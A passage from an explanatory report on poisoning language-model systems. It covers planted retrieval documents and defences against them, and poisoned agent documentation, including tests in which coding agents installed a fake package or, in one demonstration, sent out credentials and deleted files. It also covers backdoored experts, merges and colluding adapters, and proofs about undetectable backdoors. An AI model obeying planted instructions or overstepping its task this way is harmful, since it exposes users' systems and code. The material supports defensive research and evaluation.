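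The results come from old models. The main one was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and success on the other three, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, ranged from 49 to 54 percent. Current models may well weigh conflicting sources better. The attacker also had full access to the search model. When Qian reused the same documents against five other search systems, they reached the top ten 65 percent of the time on average, and the model endorsed the false answer 39 percent of the time.

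The attack often failed on well-established facts such as the speed of light, where the model answered from its training instead of the document. This is limited reassurance, because people add a corpus to a model for subjects its training covers poorly, and there the training provides little to contradict a false document.

Human readers did not reliably detect the poisoned documents either. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 600 documents and flagged 15 percent of the poisoned ones as suspicious, compared with 7 percent of the ordinary ones. They flagged 57 percent of the documents from PoisonedRAG, whose prose was clumsier, so reading a corpus mainly catches careless attackers.

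### Filtering the search results

The simplest automatic filter rejects oddly worded text by measuring its perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text poorly. In Qian's tests, this filter caught 94 percent of the documents from an earlier attack at one threshold, but only 9 percent of the fluent attack documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues likewise found that attacks in plain language had lower perplexity than clean documents, so the filter would reject the clean ones first.

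Another option is to reject documents that match the wording of the question too closely. Sung and colleagues found a threshold that removed every planted text containing the full question. This barely affected ordinary search on SciFact but halved its quality on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. The threshold also missed many planted texts that contained only part of the question. A stricter threshold removed nearly all of those but made ordinary search close to useless, with scores below 0.1 on both collections.

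Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two subtler methods. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, five in most of their tests, and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings in groups. Five fragments give ten possible groups of three, and RAGPart runs a separate search for each and keeps the documents that turn up most often. An attacker may add a passage to make an irrelevant document match the question, but that passage affects only one or two fragments, and the averaging weakens its effect.

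RAGMask works on the documents that the search has returned. It hides a few words at a time and recomputes how well the document matches the question. If hiding some words makes the match score drop sharply, RAGMask treats them as suspicious, removes them and ranks the documents again.

RAGPart and RAGMask both stopped most of the attacks in the tests. On Natural Questions with Contriever, a common dense retriever, the strongest attack got a poisoned document into the results for 91 percent of questions. RAGPart reduced this to 6 percent and RAGMask to 8 percent.

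The researchers state that RAGPart and RAGMask keep the search useful, but their figures do not really support this. Without a defence, the retriever Contriever found at least one correct document for 78 percent of the questions. This share fell to 69 percent with RAGMask and 54 percent with RAGPart. With ANCE, another retriever, RAGPart reduced it from 55 to 18 percent. At that rate, a clinic that used RAGPart with ANCE would lose about two thirds of its useful answers to guard against an attack that may never happen.

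An operator can adjust the trade-off between blocking the attack and preserving useful retrieval. On a set of financial questions, a strict version of RAGMask cut the attack's success rate from 95 to 7 percent, but useful retrieval fell from 74 to 66 percent. A looser version kept useful retrieval at 73 percent, but the attack succeeded 28 percent of the time.

A more basic limitation is that both methods assume the attacker added something to an irrelevant document to make the search return it. A forged leaflet on the antibiotic needs no such addition. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. They argue that no defence at the search stage can catch such a document, and they seem to be right, since the search model only measures what a text is about.

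### Testing a document's effect on the answer

The alternative is to look at what each document does to the model's answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, do this by leaving documents out. (An unrelated defence from 2025 has the same name.) The system first answers the question with all the retrieved documents, and then again with each document missing in turn. Every document i gets a score

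A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document i, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when document i is missing. The system discards the document with the highest score and answers once more.

Suppose four genuine leaflets give four days, one forgery gives zero, and the model answers zero. Leaving out the forgery changes the answer to four days, while leaving out a genuine leaflet doesn't change it, so the forgery gets the highest score and the system removes it.

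In the tests on Natural Questions, attacks on dense retrievers succeeded 3 to 10 percent of the time without the filter and never with it. The filter requires six rounds of generation per question instead of one. But the attacks were weak even without the filter, and each condition had only 33 to 190 questions on which an attack could have succeeded. No successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 9 percent. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once and did not test the filter against PoisonedRAG.

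That omission matters because the filter misses forgeries that agree with each other, and PoisonedRAG inserts five texts that agree. If two forgeries both give zero days, leaving out either one still leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and neither document stands out. Kumar and colleagues describe this weakness and suggest removing documents one after another, but they have not measured how well that works.

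TRACE, the method in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, uses the agreement between planted texts as its signal. It calculates how strongly each token x in a document pushes the model towards starting an answer:

influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | document)‖

Here y is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how much the probability of that opening would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. If the same influential phrase appears in several of the retrieved documents, TRACE runs a second check on it and raises an alarm if the pattern persists. The phrase is often the answer the attacker wanted the model to give, so the operator can also learn the attack's goal.

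Against PoisonedRAG, a balanced setting caught 88 percent of attacks and identified the planted answer in 81 percent, but it also raised false alarms for 13 percent of clean questions. When the researchers picked clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39 percent. That test used only 17 sets, but the increase makes sense because genuine documents also agree with each other. If one question in a thousand is under attack, an operator who handles 10,000 questions at the balanced setting would catch about nine of the ten attacks and get about 1,300 false alarms.

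TRACE does not cover single-document attacks, and because it needs gradients, an operator can only use it with a model whose weights they can access. In principle it complements the leave-one-out filter, since TRACE looks for agreement and the filter looks for a single outlier. Nobody has tested the two together, and it is unclear how they would handle two planted texts among three genuine ones.

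RAGForensics, an earlier method, runs only after someone notices a wrong answer. It then uses a language model to identify which documents in the corpus support that answer. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it found 85 to 99 percent of the attacks, depending on the model and the questions. On Llama-3.1-8B it took about nine seconds per question, while TRACE took just over one. It cannot prevent the first wrong answer, but it lets the operator find and delete the offending document, which is a much cleaner repair than any available for a backdoored adapter.

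### What a certificate guarantees

These results cover only the attacks that were tested. Certified defences aim to guarantee protection against every attack up to a certain size. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers, so a planted document cannot influence how the model reads the others.

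A plain majority vote shows how the guarantee works. Say the search returns five documents. Without an attack, the right answer gets a votes and the most popular wrong answer gets b. An attacker then plants m documents in the results. In the worst case, each replaces a document that voted for the right answer and votes for the wrong one, so the count becomes a − m against b + m. The right answer is certain to win if

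a − b > 2m

If all five leaflets give four days, then a = 5 and b = 0, and the answer still wins by three votes to two when two of the documents are planted. With three planted documents, it has only two votes against three, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose only three of the five documents mention the waiting period, and the other two contribute no votes. Then a = 3, and the guarantee covers one planted document but not two. If one of the other two is instead an outdated leaflet that gives the period as two days, the lead shrinks to 3 − 1 = 2. A single planted document can then force a tie, so the guarantee no longer covers even one. An attack may still fail without the guarantee, but the operator has no assurance that it will.

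The limit m counts planted documents in the search results, not in the corpus, so the tiny fractions in the PoisonedRAG experiment don't show that an attack would stay within it. In the keyword search on SciFact, all five planted texts reached the top ten on average. Even if all ten documents had been genuine and in agreement beforehand, the planted texts would have replaced five of them and left the vote at five against five. A certificate guarantees only that the attacker can't change the outcome of the vote, so if most of the genuine leaflets are out of date, the system will reliably give the outdated answer.

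Pathmanathan and colleagues object that such methods are too demanding for ordinary systems, because each document must be sufficient to answer the question by itself, the search must return many such documents, and the operator must pay for a separate answer from each. Qian's experiments support this objection. A vote over five passages, modelled on RobustRAG, reduced the success rate of a single planted document only from 57.5 to 38.2 percent. One document cannot overturn a three-vote lead, so the genuine passages presumably lacked such a lead in many cases.

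ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, takes account of how reliable each document appears. Sung and colleagues say it offers stronger protection and has its own guarantees. The benefit must depend on how hard the signs of reliability are to fake.

The next table compares the defences. The last two rows are from Qian, and the final one adds keyword search and a second model that re-ranks the results.

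| Defence | What the attack rate counts | Without defence (%) | With defence (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | Poisoned document in results | 91 | 6 | Correct document found for 54% of questions, not 78% |
| RAGMask | Poisoned document in results | 91 | 8 | Correct document found for 69% of questions, not 78% |
| RAGuard's leave-one-out filter | Poisoned document outranks the correct one and misleads the model | 3–10 | 0 | 6 times the generation |
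| Vote over 5 passages | False answer endorsed | 57.5 | 38.2 | 5 times the response time |
| Vote over 10 passages, with other defences | False answer endorsed | 57.5 | 21.3 | 11 times the response time |

The rows cannot be used to rank the defences because the attacks were so different. RAGuard's result of zero was measured against the weakest attacks, while the voting defences faced some of the strongest. Qian's most resource-intensive combination still let through one attack in five, even with only one planted document per question.

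### Documentation for coding agents

Programmers increasingly let AI agents look up how software works before writing code that uses it, and several services now collect this documentation from volunteers. An agent reads the documentation in order to act on it, as it does with an agent skill, so a false sentence can become code on someone's computer without any person having believed it.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng launched Context Hub, a service that supplies community-contributed documents to AI agents. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, maintainers accept or reject them, and agents fetch the accepted ones. In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a poisoned document were accepted. Shmueli develops LAP, a rival service that takes no community contributions, and published the results as LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli discloses this conflict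 of interest and describes the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

Shmueli wrote false guides to two payment services, Plaid and Stripe. Both told the agent to use a nonexistent software package and to record it in the project's standing instructions, a file AI agents read at the start of every session. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude then worked through the guides, 80 times each.

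| Result, out of 80 runs | Haiku (smallest) | Sonnet | Opus (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the fake package into the project's code or package list | 80 | 35 | 0 |
| Changed the standing instructions | 71 | 46 | 15 |
| Warned the user | 0 | 38 | 39 |

The models differed greatly, which suggests that the generation condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Sonnet also wrote the fake package less often when given more computation, in 13 of 20 runs at the lowest effort setting and 7 of 20 at the highest. In some runs, it warned the user about the package but added it anyway. Opus never added the package to the code, but in 15 runs, all with the Stripe guide, it put the package into the standing instructions. Later agents working on the project and colleagues who copied it would read those instructions, even if someone had since corrected the guide.

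The test probably overstates how often these failures would happen in practice. The agents had instructions to consult Context Hub and follow the set-up steps in its documentation, and agents configured to follow it less strictly might have failed less often. LAP also served the guides from a local copy, so the experiment skipped maintainer review.

There is only indirect evidence on how likely maintainers are to accept a malicious document. They had accepted 58 of the 97 contributions they had closed, or 60 percent, according to Briefly's *Documentation can contain malicious instructions for agents*, a summary of a report in The Register. That rate is not a malicious document's chance of acceptance, because most of the 58 were presumably honest and useful, and nobody knows how many of the other 39 were rejected for safety reasons. Shmueli's observations in SC Media's *New Context Hub service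 potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* are more telling. Shmueli notes that documentation was accepted quickly and that the public repository showed no sign of automatic scanning, but adds that outsiders cannot see what checks the team runs internally.

Context7, a similar service run by the company Upstash, lets the maintainers of a software library supply instructions for AI assistants. Researchers at the security company Noma Labs found that the service passed these instructions on unchanged, through a channel that agents trusted. They named the flaw, which did not depend on a maintainer's judgement, ContextCrush. In their demonstration, an agent that had only looked up a library sent private credentials to an outside address and deleted files.

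Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Noma Labs disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026 and that Upstash released a fix on 23 February, which cleans the instructions and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack, but Context7 had more than 8 million downloads, so the potential reach was considerable. Noma Labs also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores, which is a problem for any defence that relies on how reliable a document appears.

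The US government's vulnerability database did not list the flaw until August, six months after the fix, so companies that relied on it would have learned of the flaw very late. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10, assigned by the security firm VulnCheck, although press reports had called the flaw critical. VulnCheck rated the damage to Context7 itself as none and the damage to connected systems as high. Operators who prioritize repairs by severity score might well put such a flaw near the bottom of the list.

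Agents also read documentation that no service has collected. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an August 2026 Ars Technica report that documentation files on more than 100 websites pointed to potentially dangerous code, which many agents installed automatically when they visited. There was no maintainer to reject these files and no company to release a fix for everyone.

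## Experiments on merged models, expert modules and combined adapters

An operator can delete a false document from a retrieval corpus, but modules made of weights are harder to separate once someone has combined them. People often combine them. The rural clinic, for example, might want one model that can answer questions about drug doses and interpret laboratory reports, and the cheapest way to get one is to combine modules made by two strangers.

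### Merging and routing

Merging combines models that different people have trained from the same base model. The software subtracts the base model's weights from each trained model's weights, which leaves the changes that the training made. It then adds a weighted sum of these changes to the base:

merged = base + c₁(model₁ − base) + c₂(model₂ − base) + …

Whoever merges the models chooses the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.58 in the dose model and 0.46 in the laboratory model, so the changes are +0.08 and −0.04. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52. An adapter's BA is already a change of this kind, so adding two adapters to a base model is also a merge.

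Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, and several methods try to limit the loss. TIES drops the smallest changes and, for each weight, keeps only those in the dominant direction. DARE drops a random share p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the expected total the same.

A mixture of experts keeps the parts separate. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. A mixture replaces it with several such networks, the experts, and a router. For a token represented by a list of numbers x, the router computes a score for every expert, picks the best few (often two) and converts their scores into shares p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1. The layer's output is

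y = p₁M₁(x) + p₂M₂(x)

where M₁(x) and M₂(x) are the outputs of the chosen experts. The router chooses again at every layer and for every token, so a single sentence may pass through many different combinations.

After an attack, an operator can delete an expert from a mixture, but a merged model has no separate expert to delete, because merging adds the contributors' weights together and nobody can tell from a summed weight who contributed what.

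### FlexOlmo and its successors

Hospitals, publishers and companies often have text that would improve a language model but that they may not share. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a mixture to which such organisations can contribute without handing over their data. Their design, developed at the non-profit research institute Ai2, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text and gives every data owner a copy.
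2. Each owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model. One expert stays frozen, as do the layers that the experts share. The owner trains only the other expert, on private data. Every owner's expert thus learns to work beside the same frozen partner, which makes it compatible with the other owners' experts.
3. The owner also trains a router embedding r, a list of numbers that represents the subject matter of the data. The expert's score for a token x is r·x + b, where b is a negative number that favours the public expert in doubtful cases.
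4. The owners send in their experts and embeddings. The developer places the experts side by side and stacks the embeddings to form the router. Further training of the router, on public text, is optional.
5. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that expert and its embedding, and the rest of the model continues to work without retraining.

Shi and colleagues acted as all the owners, using seven datasets that included news, code and Reddit posts. The finished model had 37 billion weights and used four of its eight experts for each token. They reported an average improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but the averages in their tables rise by less, from 42.4 to 52.4 points with all eight experts (24 percent) and from 36.9 to 47.8 with four (30 percent). Much of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8 to 49, and programming, where it rose from 1 to 17.

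The separate experts did much worse than the mixture. The news expert averaged 32.5 points and the programming expert 30.7, both well below the public model. Even when contributors are honest, testing one expert alone is a poor way to predict how the mixture will perform.

The researchers also tested whether outsiders could extract an owner's data from the finished model, and recovered 0.7 percent of the sampled documents. This test measures a risk to owners, not the risk that an owner is dishonest. A dishonest owner would also have some influence over the router, because each contributor supplies the embedding that determines when its expert runs.

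Full-size experts take up a lot of memory. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced FlexOlmo's experts with adapters, keeping one full-size public expert for the adapters to modify. The best version scored 47.18 with 10.75 billion weights, while a mixture of full-size experts scored 45.46 with 33.27 billion. Reasoning tasks needed higher-rank adapters than factual tasks did, and shrinking the mathematics expert reduced its performance.

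This work belongs to a Danish project to pool the expertise of hospitals, universities and public bodies. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the aim is for users to download only the languages and subjects they need and run the combination on their own hardware. Known institutions are much safer contributors than anonymous account holders. But each user would choose a different set of experts, and many of those sets would be new.

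In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Their system, BAR, has separate experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety, and a developer can add or replace one without retraining the others. It scored 49.1 points, compared with 47.8 for repeating post-training on all the data together and 50.5 for a more compute-intensive retraining that also repeated an earlier stage. Adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, which means that much of this model's safe behaviour depends on one module.

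### One malicious contribution among honest ones

*MoEvil* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benign experts in a mixture dilute a malicious one when they are the majority. In the test scenario, a developer downloads four small experts, for mathematics, programming, reasoning and medicine, and combines them. The attacker makes only the mathematics expert and has no access to the assembly. The researchers sent the mixture 520 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

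A mixture based on Llama answered 0.6 percent of the requests harmfully with four benign experts, and 79.4 percent when the attacker's expert was included. For a mixture based on Qwen, the rate rose from 2.5 to 64.0 percent. The poisoned Llama mixture scored slightly higher in mathematics than the benign one (76.7 against 76.0), so a developer who tested only its abilities would not have noticed the attack.

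Dilution worked against a cruder attack. An expert poisoned by a standard method gave harmful answers to 97 percent of the requests by itself, but the mixture containing it gave them to only 0.8 percent. Dilution helped much less against the researchers' own attack. Adding two more unpoisoned experts reduced the rate to 54.6 percent, and using a router that chose only one expert at a time reduced it to 32.9 percent.

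However, an ordinary safety test on each download would have caught the attacker's expert before assembly, because it answered 96.5 percent of the harmful requests when tested alone. The attack works on developers who skip that test or assume that the other experts will compensate.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies one model for a merge without knowing the other models, the merging method or the coefficients. They merged four versions of Llama 3 8B, including the attacker's, trained for instructions, mathematics, several languages and medical questions. For the jailbreaking test, they added a fifth model trained for safety, which made the attack harder. They tested more than 170 merged models in all.

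The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four merging methods, for prompts of a different kind from those the attacker trained on. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means the attacker trained the bad behaviour into the model without preparing it for merging.

| What the attacker wants | No attacker | Ordinary fine-tuning | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger word makes the model output a chosen web address (backdoor) | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
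| The model obeys instructions planted in its input (prompt injection) | 34.6 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| The model complies with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | 27.0 | 39.9 | 68.3 |
| The model reveals its operator's confidential instructions | 8.0 | 14.4 | 78.9 |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before merging and never afterwards. Merging a model with others may therefore remove a backdoor designed for that model alone, but it does not protect against an attacker who expects the merge.

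The attack's success also depended on choices the attacker could not control. In one series of tests, the jailbreaking success rate fell from 88 percent to 63.8 percent once the merge included five tasks. On prompts similar to the attacker's own, jailbreaking succeeded 92 percent of the time with TIES and 54 percent with DELLA, a method that discards part of each contribution. The prompt injection result was weak with every method.

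The malicious model would have looked better than clean models in performance tests. Merged models that contained it scored 127 to 134 percent of the base model's performance, while clean merges scored 121 to 127 percent. The researchers had trained the malicious model to work well after merging, which honest contributors rarely do.

### Harm that appears only in combination

Hubs face a more serious problem when a module behaves well in every test until someone combines it with another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, tried to produce this effect with an attack called TrojanMerge. They altered two models in each of three families (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and then merged each pair. The merged models answered 71.9 to 85.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 1.9 to 24.0 percent for merges of the unaltered models.

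Of the three model families Li and colleagues altered, only Mistral stayed about as safe as the original when used alone, although they describe all three this way. One altered Llama 2 model answered 26.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 3.1 percent for the original, and one altered Llama 3 model answered 23.3 percent, compared with 1.0 percent. Anyone who compared these models with the originals would have seen the difference. The attacker also had to supply both models. Where the researchers had not fixed the merging settings in advance, they reported the settings that did the most harm.

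*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that needs only one malicious model. The attacker's model refuses harmful requests when used alone, with or without the trigger. After a developer merges it with benign models built from the same base, the trigger makes the merged model comply with harmful requests. The researchers report that the attack worked across several model types and merging methods and that existing backdoor detectors missed it.

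They also prove, under certain assumptions, that such a model can exist. Its weights must lie close to the border between safe and unsafe behaviour, so that the changes from the other models can push it across. Merging is common enough to make this attack worthwhile. They count more than 160 merged models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

Adapters provide the clearest example of components that are safe alone but unsafe together. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) trained one adapter for mathematics and another to imitate Shakespeare's style. With only one adapter loaded, the model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the base model, and in many tests it answered none of them. With both loaded, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 100 percent of the requests according to one classifier and 91.1 percent according to another. Llama 3 8B reached 98.2 percent. The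 requests contained no trigger, because loading both adapters was enough to produce the unsafe answers.

Ding's main test used requests from the same collection as the training data, and the rates were lower on a second, harder collection. The victim also has to load both adapters. Few people would pick a given pair by chance, but an author who publishes both can recommend using them together, and the recommendation would look like ordinary advice.

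*LoRango* (2026) reports the same effect in image generators, where users routinely load one adapter for a character and another for a style. A matching pair of adapters produced the attacker's image 97.9 to 98.7 percent of the time, while either adapter alone did so at most 4.6 percent of the time. Loading four unrelated adapters alongside the pair did not prevent this. Adapters from different pairs almost never triggered the effect, so a tester who tried random combinations would probably find nothing.

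### The number of combinations

A hub could respond by testing adapters together as well as alone. If a base model has n adapters, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,909 adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-2-7B form about 1.82 million pairs. The table shows how long the testing would take if each test took one minute on one machine.

| Adapters loaded together | Number of combinations | Time on one machine |
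|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,909 | 32 hours |
| 2 | 1.82 million | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 1.16 billion | 2,200 years |
| 4 | 552 billion | 1 million years |

A large company could test every pair of adapters in less than two weeks with 100 machines. Each new adapter would then add 1,909 tests, or about 32 machine-hours. Testing every triple would take the same machines 22 years. An attacker who knew that a hub tested every pair could presumably spread the harm over three adapters, although Ding demonstrated the attack only with two.

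These figures also assume that everyone loads each adapter at full strength. If users choose among ten strengths for each adapter, every pair yields 100 models. In Ding's example, a hub with 10,000 adapters has about 50 million pairs and 2^10,000 possible sets, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Operators who fix their adapters in advance have far fewer combinations to test. A clinic that always runs the same two adapters has only one. Testing is harder when users or software choose the combination. A server that lets users pick any set from 20 experts offers over a million sets, and a system that merges adapters during a request may use coefficients it has never used before.

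### Testing the combined system

Chen and colleagues urge developers to audit models both before and after merging. They did not test this advice, but the attack experiments are good evidence for part of it. Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ding measured their success by sending plain harmful requests to the finished model and counting how many it answered. A developer who did the same would have discovered all three attacks. Zhang and colleagues concede the same about their jailbreaking, prompt injection and instruction-stealing attacks, which need no secret trigger, so a tester would measure the same success rate as the attacker.

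Developers still need to test modules before merging them. The cruder poisoned expert in Kim and colleagues' study was almost undetectable inside the mixture but obvious when tested alone, and a developer who later removed some of the benign experts would have exposed its behaviour.

Testing adapters in combination does not solve the problem of triggers. The backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' merged models appears only with the right word, and the October 2026 attack needs a trigger as well as a merge. Behavioural detectors for single adapters depend heavily on trying inputs close to the trigger, and merging does not help the tester find it. The tests also covered mostly refusals, and a list of harmful requests would not reveal that two adapters together favoured one manufacturer's drug.

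The basic checks in *Audit Before You Merge* take little effort and are worth running before a merge, because including adapters that failed them inflated the measured interference between modules by about 10 percentage points. The checks find mislabelled and empty files, but a competent attacker's adapter would pass them.

### Weakening an attack without finding it

Kim and colleagues tried to outweigh the malicious expert with a defensive one. They trained the programming expert further to refuse harmful requests and to make the router send it more of them. The rate of harmful answers fell from 79.4 to 29.8 percent, with little loss of ability. This is evidence for the defence, but the test favoured it because the defender used the same collection of harmful requests as the attacker. They also gave the finished mixture further safety training. Training only the router took little compute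 and reduced the risk but did not remove it, especially with several poisoned experts. They conclude that developers need to retrain the experts too, which gives up much of the saving in compute that made a mixture attractive.

Another defence treats the backdoor itself as a set of changes to the weights. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define

backdoor vector = backdoored model − clean model

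where both models have had training for the same task. Adding the vector to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. A defender does not have the attacker's vector, but the researchers found that the strongest known attacks on merging resemble each other, because they exploit weaknesses in the same base model. They therefore made a simple backdoor of their own, with a white square in the image as its trigger, and subtracted its vector from a merge of nine clean models and one backdoored model.

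The better of the defence's two versions weakened the attack but did not stop it, reducing its success from 84.0 to 65.3 percent on one set of images and from 27.3 to 16.6 percent on another. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Against a stronger attack that Pawlak and colleagues designed, the same defence reduced success only from 99.99 to 99.89 percent and from 97.2 to 89.2 percent.

All these models classify images. The researchers leave open whether the method applies to language models, so for the modules discussed here it is only a proposal. They also cite an older idea, that merging a backdoored model with others can itself cancel the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' results support that idea for language models when the attacker did not plan for merging, and contradict it when the attacker did.

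### Removing a suspect module

FlexOlmo provides the best evidence that an operator can remove a module. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed nearly the same at unrelated tasks. Since the owner had trained only that expert and its router embedding, deleting both removes everything the owner contributed. This is strictly true only if nobody tuned the router after combining the experts, because that tuning adjusts all the embeddings together. It is reasonable to expect that a malicious expert could be removed as completely, but the experiment tested only a benign one.

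The operator first has to know which module to remove. With a mixture of four experts, they could repeat the safety test four times, leaving out a different expert each time, and see which removal stops the harmful answers. For a colluding pair of adapters, removing either one should be enough, since each was safe alone. But like the leave-one-out filter for documents, this search fails if two experts are independently harmful.

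With a merged model, only someone who kept the original models can undo the damage, by merging them again without the suspect one.

BAR falls between these cases because deleting an expert would leave behind its contribution to the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing those layers, as FlexOlmo does, worked badly for post-training, so they let each expert's training change some of them and then averaged the results. To remove a suspect expert's contribution too, the developer would have to average the shared layers again without that expert's version and retrain the router. Morrison and colleagues needed only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data to train the router.

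## What theory says about inspecting a model's weights

An operator can only remove a module after coming to suspect it, so a buyer with no particular suspicion would prefer to learn whether it is backdoored by inspecting the file. Detectors for single adapters did well on some test sets and badly on others. Since 2022 cryptographers have studied whether a buyer with full access to the weights and enough computing power can always tell a clean model from a backdoored one. Under standard assumptions, this is impossible for some kinds of model, but it is much less clear how far the result applies to the files on a hub.

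### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

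Suppose the bank runs a detector on a model that may be honest or backdoored. The detector's advantage is

advantage = | P(alarm, if backdoored) − P(alarm, if clean) |

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, while one that guesses, or that raises an alarm for every model, has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has an advantage very close to 0. A detector is efficient if its running time grows moderately with the size of the model, which excludes trying every possible key.

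A detector with query access can only send inputs to the model and read the answers, as with a model behind a web service. A detector with full access also has the weights, the design and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability with full access is the stronger guarantee, because a detector with full access can do everything that query access allows and more. Anyone who downloads a module from a hub has its weights, so the stronger guarantee is the relevant one.

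### The 2022 results

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) in a way that is undetectable with query access alone. They assumed only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Without the backdoor's secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

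That last part holds even for someone who has the weights. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that it is easy to find on inspection that the trainer added something. A buyer could therefore reject the model without learning the trigger.

The proofs for full access cover only two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The proof for random Fourier feature networks assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar problems. The proof for random ReLU networks assumes that a planted group of mutually connected points is hard to find in a large random graph.

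In both cases the trainer can use exactly the training method and data the customer specified, and needs to control only the random numbers. A complete record of the data and code would therefore not rule out such a backdoor.

An undetectable backdoor may not be useful, though. With the Fourier version, anyone who sees one altered input can alter others in the same way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the owner's.

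Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. This rewriting lets their query-access backdoors survive further training, but the researchers left open whether it can do the same for their full-access backdoors. A buyer who tried to fine-tune a rewritten network would at least notice that it learned nothing.

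### Unlimited computing power

The 2022 proofs apply only to efficient detectors. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this limit for a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner substantially change any input while barely changing the output. The owner could, for example, make a recognition system treat two different pictures as nearly identical.

Their proof covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must roughly preserve distances. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no detector can have an advantage above

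√(m/n)

If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this is √0.0001 = 0.01. If we ignore those factors, a detector that flags 5 percent of clean models would flag at most 6 percent of backdoored ones, no matter how much computing power it used.

This is possible because clean networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. Finding such a pair is computationally infeasible, but the malicious trainer knows one from the start. A computer with unlimited power could find pairs in both clean and backdoored networks, so finding one would not help tell them apart. The difference is almost entirely in what the trainer knows, which inspecting the file cannot reveal.

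The language models on hubs do not have this design, since their makers train the first layer along with the rest.

### How far the results reach real language models

The full-access proofs are hard to extend to ordinary models because they compare a backdoored network with a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known distribution, so there is no precise description of a clean model.

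In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. With a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any network, and nobody can detect the backdoor even with full access to the network. For language models, the researchers also assume a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

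They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. A module obfuscated in this way would also attract attention, because modules on hubs normally are not.

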